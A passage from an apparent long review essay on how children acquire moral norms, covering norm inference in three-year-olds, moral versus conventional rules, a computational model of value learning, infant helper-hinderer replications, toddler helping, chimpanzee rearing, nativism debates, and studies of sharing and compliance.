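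A learner that reads corrections as messages can also get more than Turing's limit of one bit from each reward or punishment. The teacher's choice of example conveys information in addition to the "good" or "bad". With rules A and B, each chosen example shifted the odds by a factor of four, which is two bits of evidence. Tone, facial expression and a reason such as "that hurts her" add more. But a child gets this extra information only if she understands people well enough to consider what they mean. A learner that treats a correction purely as a low score gets no message from the choice of example and misses any tone or explanation that the score leaves out.

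### Norms from a single action

Young children will also infer a rule when nobody has corrected anyone. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 German three-year-olds with objects that had no obvious use. In one task, an adult put a small building block on a polystyrene board and used a suction cup to push it into a gutter at one end. The child then had a turn. Next, a puppet that had been "asleep" during the demonstration got the block into the gutter by tilting the board instead, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

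The adult never said there was a right way to do it. For half the children, he acted as though he knew the objects and was using them in the usual way. For the other half, he looked puzzled, played around with the objects and seemed to make up the action. The researchers also varied whether he taught the child directly, using eye contact and the child's name, or worked alone at another table while the child happened to see him.

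Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the action, and in 1.13 when he seemed to invent it. In the first group, 29 of the 32 children protested at least once, compared with 17 of the 32 in the second. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no difference. Children also copied the familiar-looking action more often, so they might simply have objected to anyone who played differently from them. But when the researchers looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the adult exactly, children still protested in 70% of those tasks when the action seemed familiar and 42% when it seemed improvised.

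The children evidently paid attention to what the adult's manner implied. A person who handles an object confidently is probably following an established practice, which other people can get wrong. Two features of the experiment may have increased protest, though they applied equally to all the groups. Max sometimes made real mistakes in the warm-up tasks, which showed the children that he was fallible and that they could intervene. The researchers also counted commands such as "Take the thing!" as protest, along with statements about how the game goes.

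*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports that three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult perform an action once, even though nothing the adult said or did suggested one. The children then enforced the norm when someone else "broke" it. The researchers describe children of this age as "promiscuous normativists", who readily conclude that the way one person does something is the way everyone should do it.

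This readiness extends to rules that children make up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think of a way to play with a toy. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way. Five-year-olds protested about as often whether they had invented the game with others, invented it alone, or both invented and played it alone. Three-year-olds protested too, though less often. Telling the children that they were making a game with rules had no apparent effect at either age.

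These results make the speed of the learning less impressive. A three-year-old who infers a norm from one action may have read the situation well, or may just assume that every way of doing things is binding. The self-made rules, and the 17 children who objected even though the adult had been improvising, suggest that this assumption explains a good deal of the learning. Assuming a norm by default is a fast way to learn a community's customs, since most of what adults do confidently in front of children does follow some custom. But it also produces norms that nobody holds, which the child has to unlearn. In principle, it could also work against moral teaching, if a child sees an older child snatch a toy and concludes that this is the way to get toys.

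### Telling morality from convention

Children assume norms so freely that they need some way to sort them. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that they come to distinguish moral norms, which concern welfare, fairness and rights, from conventional norms, which are a group's agreed ways of doing things, such as eating with a fork or raising a hand before speaking. Judith Smetana and other researchers have tested this by asking children whether an act would still be wrong somewhere else, or if there were no rule against it. A child who grasps the difference should say that hitting would still be wrong but that eating with fingers might be all right.

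On this account, children learn the difference largely from what happens after each kind of act. An adult may say "no" to both, but when a girl hits her brother, he cries whether or not an adult is in the room. When she eats with her fingers, nothing happens until somebody objects. She can then reason that if hitting is wrong because it hurts, it must also be wrong at a friend's house or when a teacher permits it, since it still hurts. But if eating with fingers is wrong only because people have agreed not to do it, it stops being wrong where they have agreed otherwise.

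Knowing the reason for a rule is a more powerful way to generalise than the size principle. A child can use the size principle to infer how far to extend a set of examples, but if she knows the reason, she knows what to look for in situations that resemble none of them. A girl who knows that hitting is wrong because it hurts can work out that it is wrong to shut her brother's fingers in a drawer, even if no one has ever told her so. The mothers in Dahl's study often gave this reason when they explained why a child must not harm others.

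Children seem to start reacting differently to moral and conventional violations at a later age than the interview studies imply. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* compared how three-year-olds and five-year-olds responded when they saw norms being broken. Both ages protested against both kinds of violation, and most children did so even when the violation did not affect them. The five-year-olds tattled mainly about the moral violation and were more upset by it, while the three-year-olds reacted to the two in much the same way. This fits the result of *No Fair!*, in which four-year-olds were about as reluctant to excuse a broken convention as a moral violation. Children seem to learn that a rule exists first, and only gradually work out whether it is moral or conventional.

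Children can also learn that an act is wrong without seeing it hurt anyone. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, told seven-year-olds about unfamiliar acts that involved people's bodies or nature and did no apparent harm. The children became more likely to call these acts "wrong" after an adult expressed disgust or anger about them. Making the children feel disgusted, without any such statement, did not have this effect. Adults can teach a norm with little feedback this way, but they can teach a prejudice just as easily as a good moral rule.

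Agreement among people is another clue. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, argue that consensus is evidence about whether a moral claim holds for everyone or only relative to some group, and their experiments indicate that people use it that way. If people from every background condemn an act, they are more likely to share a reason than to be following a local custom. A young child has met few people, mostly from one community, so this clue is weak for her and a local taboo can look universal.

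### A model that learns from watching

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, combined several of these ideas in a computer model. It covers one part of morality, which is how much weight a person gives to her own interests and to those of different people. The model has three components, for representing moral values, inferring other people's values from what they do, and setting the learner's own.

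In the model, a person's values consist of weights on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards those who cooperate with her personally) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). How much she values somebody is the sum of the weights that apply to that person, plus any personal attachment. She then judges an outcome by

(1 − *c*) × her own welfare + *c* × the sum over other people of (value she places on the person × that person's welfare),

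where *c* is one minus the weight on herself.

Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.4 on kin and 0.1 on all people. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30. Her loss counts as 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the other person is her brother, she values him at 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so his gain counts as 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5, and she tends to help. If he is a stranger, his gain counts as 0.5 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.5, and she tends to refuse. Her choices in the model are probabilistic, so she will occasionally do the opposite.

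A learner who watches this woman has to infer her weights from her choices, and the principles make that feasible. In a society of 20 people, a learner who treated every relationship separately would have to estimate how much each person values each of the 19 others, which is 380 numbers. With the principles, six weights per person are enough, or 120 in total. The weights also apply to people the woman has never met, so if she gains a nephew, the learner can already predict roughly how she will treat him.

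The model saves further effort by assuming that members of a group have similar values. The learner estimates each group's typical weights and each individual's weights at the same time, so observing one member informs her guesses about the rest. This assumption is the same kind of knowledge as Goodman's expectation about bags of marbles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues draw on earlier work on "the blessing of abstraction," which means that a learner can often grasp a general pattern before she knows the particular cases.

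They tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people, each with one relative, split into two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, no two alike. Most came from her own relative and her own group, as they would for a child. She quickly inferred those people's values and worked out who belonged to the cooperative community. She remained very uncertain about the other group's values. She was also slower and less accurate at identifying personal ties of reciprocity.

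Such evidence is sparse compared with the range of situations the learner can then handle. But 500 decisions, or 25 per person, is still a lot. An American toddler would need about two months to receive 500 corrections for harming others. The learner's evidence is also richer than a child's in one respect, because she knows exactly how much each option would benefit or harm everyone involved. Children, however, can watch other people's decisions all day without first doing anything wrong. If they learn much of their morality this way, a count of corrections leaves out most of the evidence they use.

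### From knowing values to adopting them

The model adds two motives to explain how a learner goes from inferring other people's values to having her own. The first, external alignment, moves her weights towards those of the people she values, in proportion to how much she values them. A child starts with an attachment to a caregiver and takes on the caregiver's weights. If those include a weight on the in-group, the child begins to value other members of the group, and their weights then influence hers. In the simulations, a child with a strong attachment ended up with nearly the same weights as the caregiver, while one with a weak attachment ended up closer to the group's average.

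The second motive, internal alignment, reduces conflict between the learner's principles and her feelings about particular people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention Huckleberry Finn, who grows up with the racial attitudes of his society and then befriends Jim, a runaway slave. Huck comes to care a lot about Jim, though his principles give Jim little weight. He could remove the conflict by putting less weight on race and more on people in general, which would change how he should treat many people he has never met. A single relationship would then teach him a general lesson without anyone correcting him. But in the simulations, hatred of one person made a learner with impartial values more parochial.

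Over many generations, internal alignment could change a whole society. The simulations began with people who cared mainly about kin and their own group, and without internal alignment their values changed almost not at all from one generation to the next. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person, impartial values predominated after three generations, but little changed when only 5% did. If people instead formed attachments mostly to those they already interacted with, impartial values took around ten generations to draw level with parochial ones, even at the 25% rate.

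These results are about simulated people, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that the details of their model are unlikely to be fully correct. The model also leaves out much of what a child has to learn. It has no rules of the form "don't do X, whatever the consequences", although the researchers point to work by Nichols and colleagues as a possible addition. It doesn't represent what people deserve, or explain how a learner finds out what is good or bad for someone. It also leaves out learning from praise and punishment. The researchers suggest that a punishment might teach by showing something about the punisher's values, so it should change the learner's own values if it comes from someone she loves, and much less if it comes from a stranger.

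The learner in the model also starts out knowing who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, and she already has all six principles and has to learn how to weight them. The authors do not settle where the principles come from. They think designers of AI systems will also face a trade-off over how much structure to build in. A machine with too little would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much might be unable to represent the variety of values that people hold.

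The model's most important assumption for the argument from children to AI is that the learner gives some weight to other people's welfare. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat this inclination as part of a universal human core that no one has to infer. External alignment multiplies each difference between the learner's values and another person's by how much she values that person. If she valued nobody and had no attachments, all those terms would be zero, and she would have no reason to adopt anyone's values even if she inferred them perfectly.

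## What do infants bring to moral learning?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their simulated learner some concern for others from the start. A real infant might begin with social understanding, with innate drives that favour other people, or with both. Either can exist without the other. A skilled swindler understands people well but doesn't care what happens to them, and a newborn can cry because another baby is crying without understanding anything about that baby.

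Much of the best-known research tests infants' preferences. An infant who reaches for a helpful puppet must have registered something about what the puppet did, so the reach is evidence of understanding. It is much weaker evidence of a motive to help, since people can enjoy watching kindness without ever helping anyone.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the experiment that did most to persuade people that babies have moral leanings. Infants of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. Twice it got halfway and slid back. On the third attempt, either a helper shape pushed it to the top or a hinderer shape pushed it to the bottom. When an experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants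 showed no such preference when the shapes pushed a lifeless object, so a liking for upward pushes could not explain the result.

Nobody noticed a flaw in the display for five years. As the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) recounts in *Is morality a gadget?*, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it, while the hinderer's part included a collision. Infants might have reached for whichever shape they associated with the bouncing. When Damian Scarf's team moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, infants chose the hinderer. Hamlin's team replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version did not point steadily uphill, so infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top.

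Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents repeated the hill experiment using a common plan. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) reports that they tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of the infants who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49.34% chose the helper, and of those who saw a lifeless object pushed, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other. Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which rules out a preference close to the 26 out of 28 in the original study.

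Defenders of the effect point to the rest of the literature. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, in scenarios that include comforting and fair sharing as well as helping. It puts the preference for the kinder character at 64%, with a confidence interval of 61% to 68%. By a simple binomial calculation, an experiment with 24 infants would detect a preference of that size less than one time in five. Heyes reports that only 37% of experiments by researchers outside the original group found a preference for helpers, but this is weak evidence against the effect if most small experiments would miss it anyway. However, the meta-analysis also found smaller effects in larger studies. This often means that small studies overstate an effect, although the meta-analysis detected no bias towards publishing successes.

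The most recent defence uses a different story. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), 24 infants watched puppet films over video calls. A bear lost its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. The two rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds. Infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. This is a strong result for a small study, but it measured looking rather than reaching, and the infants were slightly older than those in the 37 laboratories.

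The infants' preference for the more helpful rabbit almost vanished in a second experiment, in which one rabbit did the same thing four times and then the opposite once, while the other was consistent throughout. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and the statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether there was any preference at all. The infants also didn't look noticeably longer at the out-of-character act, so they may have missed it. When that act came first, Woo and colleagues found no preference. Real people are harder to judge than these rabbits, since a mother may return a ball and take away a pair of scissors within the same five minutes.

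The hill experiment therefore no longer supports the claim that babies under a year old prefer helpers. Babies may well prefer kind characters in other scenarios, but the preference is probably small and easily disrupted.

### Five days old

Even a solid preference at six months could have been learned. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) therefore tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 cm from a screen on which two short animations looped side by side. In the first experiment, one grey ball approached another in one animation and backed away from it in the other. The second experiment used a simpler version of the hill, with one ball pushing another up or down. Both experiments had a control version in which the second ball never moved by itself. A third experiment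 repeated the hill without a control, because the first author was changing universities and lost access to newborns.

| Average looking time in seconds | Kind act | Unkind act | Same movement towards an inert ball (kind / unkind version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding | 44.5 | 25.1 | 30.6 / 30.8 |
| Helping or hindering | 45.6 | 30.1 | 31.6 / 37.5 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated | 45.2 | 28.2 | not run |

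In each of the three experiments, 14 of the 18 newborns who saw two active balls looked longer at the kind act. Hamlin, a co-author, argues in the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts* that babies this young could hardly have learned the preference from watching people, because they sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance.

That seems right, but what the newborns prefer is less clear. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that newborns might simply like to watch two things moving in step, which happens more in helping than in hindering. They suggest that the visual system alone may pick out such patterns. The samples were small and came from one hospital, and in the second experiment the difference appeared only in the first of two one-minute trials. If 78% of newborns favour the helper on a hill, it is also odd that half-year-olds in the 37-laboratory study chose at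 random. Looking and reaching may measure different things, or a reflex of attention may fade before anything like a judgement replaces it.

The evidence that infants understand social life is firmer, and it doesn't depend on what they prefer. Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026), in *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, found that certain brain regions in six- and ten-month-olds responded more to two people facing and approaching each other than to two people turned and moving away. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* reports that infants use one character's help for another as a clue to how much the helper cares about that character in particular. An infant can learn something about who will look after whom in this way without caring whether others are looked after.

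*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* tested whether 12-month-olds see helping as trying to make someone else better off. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers turned to older children.

### Toddlers who help

Helping is better evidence of motive because the child has to act. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) staged ten small mishaps in front of 24 children aged 18 months. In one, a man hanging up washing dropped a peg and reached for it in vain. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before he asked for help. They got no reward or thanks. They seldom picked up the peg if he had thrown it down on purpose, so they evidently understood what he wanted.

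Later experiments make it unlikely that toddlers help only for what they get out of it. In another study by Warneken and Tomasello, some 20-month-olds received a toy each time they helped. Once the toys stopped, these children helped less than those who had received nothing. Robert Hepach and colleagues (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, as the children watched an adult who needed help. The pupils narrowed when either the child or somebody else helped, but stayed wide if nobody did. The children seemed to want the problem solved, whether or not they got the credit.

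Heyes objects that psychologists read such results as signs of an innate drive without asking where children might have learned to help. By 18 months, they have had plenty of opportunity to learn. In Dahl's observations of American homes, families often invited toddlers to help with small chores, then thanked and praised them. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017), Dahl and colleagues gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months several simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among infants under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they still helped more on several later occasions after the adult stopped encouraging them. Encouragement made no difference among the older infants.

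This is consistent with children learning to help through encouragement and then no longer needing it. It also means Warneken and Tomasello tested children after the most obvious effect of encouragement had worn off. But the younger infants who got no encouragement still helped sometimes, and praise can only encourage a child who likes being praised. Dahl's experiment therefore raises the question of whether infants start with a drive to take part and be liked, rather than a drive to help.

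Toddlers' willingness to help also depends on what helping requires of them. Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell (2010) found that 18-month-olds readily handed an adult something she was reaching for, but needed much more prompting to relieve her sadness or cold. Both they and 30-month-olds found it hardest to give up something of their own, such as a favourite blanket. Picking up a peg requires little of a toddler, so we can learn little about the harder parts of morality from her willingness to do it.

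### Other people's distress

When a girl makes her brother cry and her mother says "no", she can learn the reason from his tears only if she reacts to them. Newborns often start to cry when they hear another newborn cry, and many psychologists consider this a primitive form of empathy that comes from the genes.

The evidence on contagious crying is contradictory. If newborns cry in response to another baby's distress, a recording of another baby should make them cry more reliably than a recording of themselves. The studies that Geraci and colleagues cite found this. Heyes cites a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another baby's, and less at a six-month-old's cries than at another newborn's. She proposes that babies learn the reaction by hearing themselves cry whenever they are upset, until the sound alone upsets them. Cries that sound more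 like their own should then upset them more. The two patterns cannot both be generally true, and until someone settles which one is, contagious crying is poor evidence for either view.

Heyes has better evidence that experience can reshape such reactions. In one experiment, after only 16 trials in which they smiled while seeing someone grimace, or the reverse, adults tended to respond to other people's expressions with the opposite one. An innate tendency could still underlie these reactions, but a few minutes of unusual experience would be enough to reverse it.

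A baby can also catch someone's distress without feeling concern for that person. An upset baby may just want the noise to stop, and could achieve that by crawling away. Geraci and colleagues cite research that found signs of concern as early as three months, and the infants who showed more of it were more helpful later. From the 1970s onwards, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues documented that children in their second year increasingly pat, hug or fetch something for a person in distress. Mothers helped by keeping records at home. Children do these things less dependably when they caused the distress themselves, which is when concern would help most in learning not to hit.

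### Same home, different animal

Every child in these studies has both human genes and a human upbringing. To find out what the upbringing does on its own, one would have to raise an animal of another species the same way, and a few people have tried this with apes.

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her with their ten-month-old son Donald. For nine months they treated the two as alike as they could. Gua wore clothes, sat in a high chair, and got the same kisses and scoldings as Donald. *The Ape and the Child* (1933) reports that she learned to use a spoon and obey spoken requests sooner than he did, and that after a scolding she would offer kisses to make up. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to overtake her in language before the experiment ended.

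Gua's kisses suggest that she minded disapproval and wanted to be friends again. A chimpanzee therefore seems to have some of the drives that correction relies on. We can't know from the experiment whether she would have acquired human norms, because it ended when she was about 16 months old, an age when human toddlers are still hitting more each month.

Longer attempts to raise chimpanzees among people ended badly. Nim, who lived with a family in New York from the age of two weeks and learned some sign language, bit several of his teachers before researchers sent him back to a primate centre at about four. Travis, another chimpanzee, had lived in a Connecticut home from infancy and mauled a friend of his owner in 2009, when he was 13. These cases are weaker evidence than their fame suggests, because neither animal had an ordinary childhood and an enraged adult chimpanzee does far more harm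 than an enraged child. Still, years of human company and correction did not teach either animal to reliably avoid hurting people.

Warneken and Tomasello gave some of their helping tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people. The chimpanzees fetched things that their keeper was reaching for, but did not reliably help with the other tasks. It is unclear whether they failed to see what the keeper needed, or saw it and did not care. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* raises the second possibility, that chimpanzees recognise kind acts much as people do but use that information differently.

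A comparison between wolves and dogs is cleaner, because researchers could match the upbringing. Ádám Miklósi and colleagues in Budapest had people raise wolf pups by hand from their first days, and compared them with dogs. They gave the animals a food puzzle, then secretly made it impossible to solve. The dogs soon looked round at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept struggling with the puzzle. This is a small difference in attention, not a moral faculty, but a learner that doesn't look at people when it is stuck will miss much of what they could teach it, including by a frown. Dogs have this habit at least partly because people bred them for thousands of years.

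### Is there an innate moral faculty?

Some researchers believe that human infants inherit much more than attention and a few friendly drives. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, argues in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) that people have an innate moral grammar. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop the trolley by pushing a large man into its path. Both acts kill one person to save five, and few people can explain why they judge them differently. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse the acts and treat harm used as a means differently from harm that is a side effect.

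Mikhail then asks where such distinctions come from. Children of three or four already judge two acts with the same result differently depending on what the person intended. Parents do not teach a theory of means and side effects, and most could not state one. Mikhail concludes that children know more than their experience could have taught them, and that the extra knowledge must be innate. This is Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, applied to morals instead of grammar.

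The logic is sound, and Heyes accepts it, but it requires a measure of how much children could have learned, which the debate lacks. Dahl's observations can support both sides. American toddlers are corrected so often that "poverty" hardly seems to describe their evidence, but very few corrections state a general rule, and probably none mention side effects. Still, a child does not need to hear the theory stated. A child who hears "he didn't mean to" every time a sibling steps on her foot has evidence that intentions matter. Nichols and his colleagues showed that a general learner can pick up distinctions about as subtle as Mikhail's from a few examples, if it begins with suitable expectations.

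A more cautious form of nativism holds that the rules themselves are learned. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people have evolved one mechanism for acquiring whatever norms their community has, and another for obeying and enforcing them. They pointed out that every known society has norms and that these govern important matters such as food and sex. Children grasp them early without formal teaching, and people often comply even when they have nothing to gain.

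Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that none of this requires a special mechanism. All societies face similar problems of cooperation, so they could have arrived at norms independently. Reading is also very important in many societies, though nobody inherits a mechanism for it. Children could learn norms early because adults constantly "leak" their attitudes through their tone and casual remarks about others, even when they aren't trying to teach. In one study she cites, Western parents reading a picture book with their children talked about fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserved help than when the characters were outsiders. The parents probably weren't trying to teach that fairness applies only within the group.

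She also has evidence against a dedicated mechanism. Children between 4 and 13 who hear that a group commonly listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who prefers another kind, and say things like "that's not allowed". Adults also confuse what is common with what is right. A mechanism for detecting obligations should not respond to how common a behavior is. The confusion makes more sense if children learn norms with the same general tools they use to learn what dogs or birds are like. It may also explain why three-year-olds treat one person's way of playing with a toy as the rule. Brain studies partly support this account, since learning that other people share one's opinion engages the same reward system as food or money.

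Heyes proposes that people inherit general learning processes that many animals share, and that children then build their explicit moral thinking, which they use to state and debate rules, by talking and reasoning with others. She compares this explicit thinking to a gadget that each generation must reassemble from what the last one passes on. She presents her account as a framework that still needs testing. In her earlier article, she warned that models and laboratory experiments can only show how children could learn morality. Finding out how they do learn it would take close observation of their everyday lives, and there is still little of that.

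Nativists have to give up some of their favourite evidence. The largest test of the hill experiment failed to replicate its result, and an ability that appears at 18 months or three years doesn't count as early, because children have had so much correction and encouragement by then. Most nativists already accept that the content of norms varies too much to be innate. They also need to explain why children with a specialised mechanism for norms would so easily mistake what is common for what is required.

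Researchers who emphasise learning also accept that children bring something to moral learning. Nichols assumes that children start with the concepts of agent, intention and cause, which make up a large part of social understanding. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes grants that human infants are born more sociable than other apes, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning in general. Some such difference is needed to explain why chimpanzees raised in human homes did not develop as children do, even though they share the same basic learning processes. On Heyes's account, infants are born without moral rules or a mechanism specialised for acquiring them, but they watch people and enjoy their company, which makes them value people's approval.

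## Does a child who knows a rule also care about it?

By the age of three or four, most children can say that stealing and hitting are wrong, and often why, so they have at least a simple value concept. But psychologists have found in studies since the 1980s that young children often neither follow the rules they can state nor expect to feel bad about breaking them. Young children therefore often don't fit the assumption, made by people who expect pointing to be easy, that a learner who already has a value concept needs only a little training to act on it.

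### The happy wrongdoer

In 1988, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published three experiments on how children think wrongdoers feel. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the procedure. Children aged four, six and eight heard about a child who considers taking someone else's sweets while the owner is away. The experimenter first asked whether taking the sweets was allowed, to check that each participant knew the rule. In one version of the story, the child then took the sweets, and the experimenter asked how the thief felt. Other stories involved lying and pushing a child off a swing.

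Looking back on their work in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020) report that 74% of four-year-olds thought the wrongdoer would feel good, compared with 40% of six-year-olds and 10% of eight-year-olds. The youngest children expected a bystander who saw someone get hurt to feel sympathy, but they judged the wrongdoer's feelings only by whether he had got what he wanted. Psychologists now call this pattern the "happy victimizer". The original explanation was that children first learn moral rules as information and only later come to feel bound by them.

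Part of the effect comes from how researchers ask the question. Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol (2008), in *The Development of Moral Emotion Expectancies and the Happy Victimizer Phenomenon*, point out that young children favour pleasant feelings in any task of this kind and seldom search their memories unless someone urges them to. When Arsenio and Kramer (1992) pressed children to say what else the wrongdoer might feel, 66% of the six-year-olds and 88% of the eight-year-olds added a feeling such as sadness or remorse. Most four-year-olds kept to their answer even after the interviewer pointed out the victim's sadness.

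Children also attribute good feelings to wrongdoers in stories more often than to themselves, but more than half of the five- and six-year-olds in one experiment said they would feel good if they had done the deed themselves. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* reports a similar result for four stories about stealing, pushing and failing to help or share. Children called the act "not okay" in 99% of their answers, but they expected to feel good afterwards in 42% of cases and bad in only 40%.

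It is less clear that these answers measure motivation. Yuill, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Children's changing understanding of wicked desires*, found that "happy" can be the more advanced answer. They told children about a boy who wants to hit another boy on the head with a ball. In one story he succeeds, and in another he hits someone else by mistake. Seven of the ten three-year-olds said he would be sad in both stories, apparently because something bad had happened. Eight of the ten five-year-olds said he would be happy if he hit his target and sad if he missed. The five-year-olds understood that people enjoy getting what they want, even when it is bad. In a later experiment, five-year-olds called a wrongdoer pleased or remorseful depending on how prominent the researchers made the moral issue.

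The four-year-olds may be right that a thief feels good. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments in which adults predicted that cheating would make them feel guilty, but those who cheated felt better than those who did not. However, Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite research showing that two-year-olds already show guilt and that it makes them more helpful. A child may therefore feel bad after hitting her brother several years before she can predict that a story character would feel bad for doing the same.

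Still, the answers are somewhat related to behaviour. A meta-analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, found that those who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved less antisocially. This link was moderate, and the link with kind behaviour was small. But the answers are a poor guide to how an individual child will turn out. In a German study that followed about 200 children into adulthood, moral motivation at nine correlated slightly negatively with moral motivation at eighteen (−0.21), although the researchers measured it differently at the two ages.

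### Four stickers

Sharing allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare what children say with what they do. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) tested 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scented stickers in her favourite colour. One group of 58 children learned that the stickers were theirs to keep, and that they could put any number in an envelope for a child who would visit later. They then said how many stickers another child in the same situation should have given them. The other 44 children said how many stickers they should share, and guessed how many another child had left for them. In a second experiment, 59 new children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance.

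| Average number of stickers, out of four | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I should share" | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| "Another child should share" | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| "Another child did share" (a guess) | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| "I would share" (a prediction) | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Actually shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |

Children of every age thought it was right to give away about half, but the youngest gave away only an eighth. Of the youngest, 30% gave as much as they said another child should, compared with 42% of the five- and six-year-olds and 76% of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

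The design let Smith and colleagues rule out some explanations. Young children don't think the norm applies only to others, since they said they should share about half too. They also don't seem to keep their stickers because they expect other children to be selfish. The youngest guessed that the other child had left them nearly three stickers, though this may have been wishful thinking.

A child might also intend to share but then give in to the temptation to keep the stickers. To test this, the researchers had the children who shared play a game in which they had to say "day" when they saw a moon and "night" when they saw a sun. Children who were better at holding back the obvious answer shared slightly more, but the link disappeared once the researchers took age into account. The second experiment provides stronger evidence against this explanation. The three- and four-year-olds predicted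 that they would keep most of the stickers, so they had not planned to share more and then given in to temptation.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the norm stays the same between ages three and eight, while children give it increasing weight against their own wishes. In the terms of Kleiman-Weiner's model, a younger child has inferred the values around her but has not yet adopted them. Smith and colleagues also found that 81% of the oldest children's codable explanations for what they had shared mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 20% of the youngest children's. This can't show that thinking about fairness made the older children generous, because a child who had just kept all four stickers could hardly give fairness as her reason.

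The experiment has other weaknesses. Only 11 of the three- and four-year-olds made a real choice about sharing. The test may also have missed a role for self-control, because a child could keep all her stickers by doing nothing. Sharing half of one's property with a stranger is a demanding standard, and Smith and colleagues note that adults often fall short of what they consider fair, so the gap may never close completely. But the basic result is hard to dismiss, because the youngest children knew the norm, applied it to themselves and correctly predicted that they would not follow it.

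### Alone with a forbidden toy

A child who follows a rule may have adopted it, or she may only be responding to the adult in the room. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska calls the first kind of obedience committed compliance, in which the child embraces her mother's wishes as her own and follows them eagerly. She calls the second situational compliance, in which the child cooperates half-heartedly and needs her mother to keep up the pressure.

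In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) observed 108 children in Iowa at 14 months and most of them again at 22, 33 and 45 months. The laboratory looked like a living room, with very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. Each mother told her child not to touch them and enforced the rule during play and a snack. For each period in which the child paid attention to the toys, coders recorded committed compliance if she looked without touching, turned away on her own or said something like "no-no toys". They recorded situational compliance if she stopped when her mother intervened but was soon hovering around the shelf again.

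The researchers then tested internalisation, meaning whether the child kept to the rule without supervision. The mother repeated the prohibition, gave the child a dull sorting task and went into the next room. After a minute, an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three of the forbidden toys for a minute and left. The child then had another six minutes alone with the toys. Coders recorded what the child did in every five-second interval, and gave a high score if the child looked without touching and waited a long time before playing.

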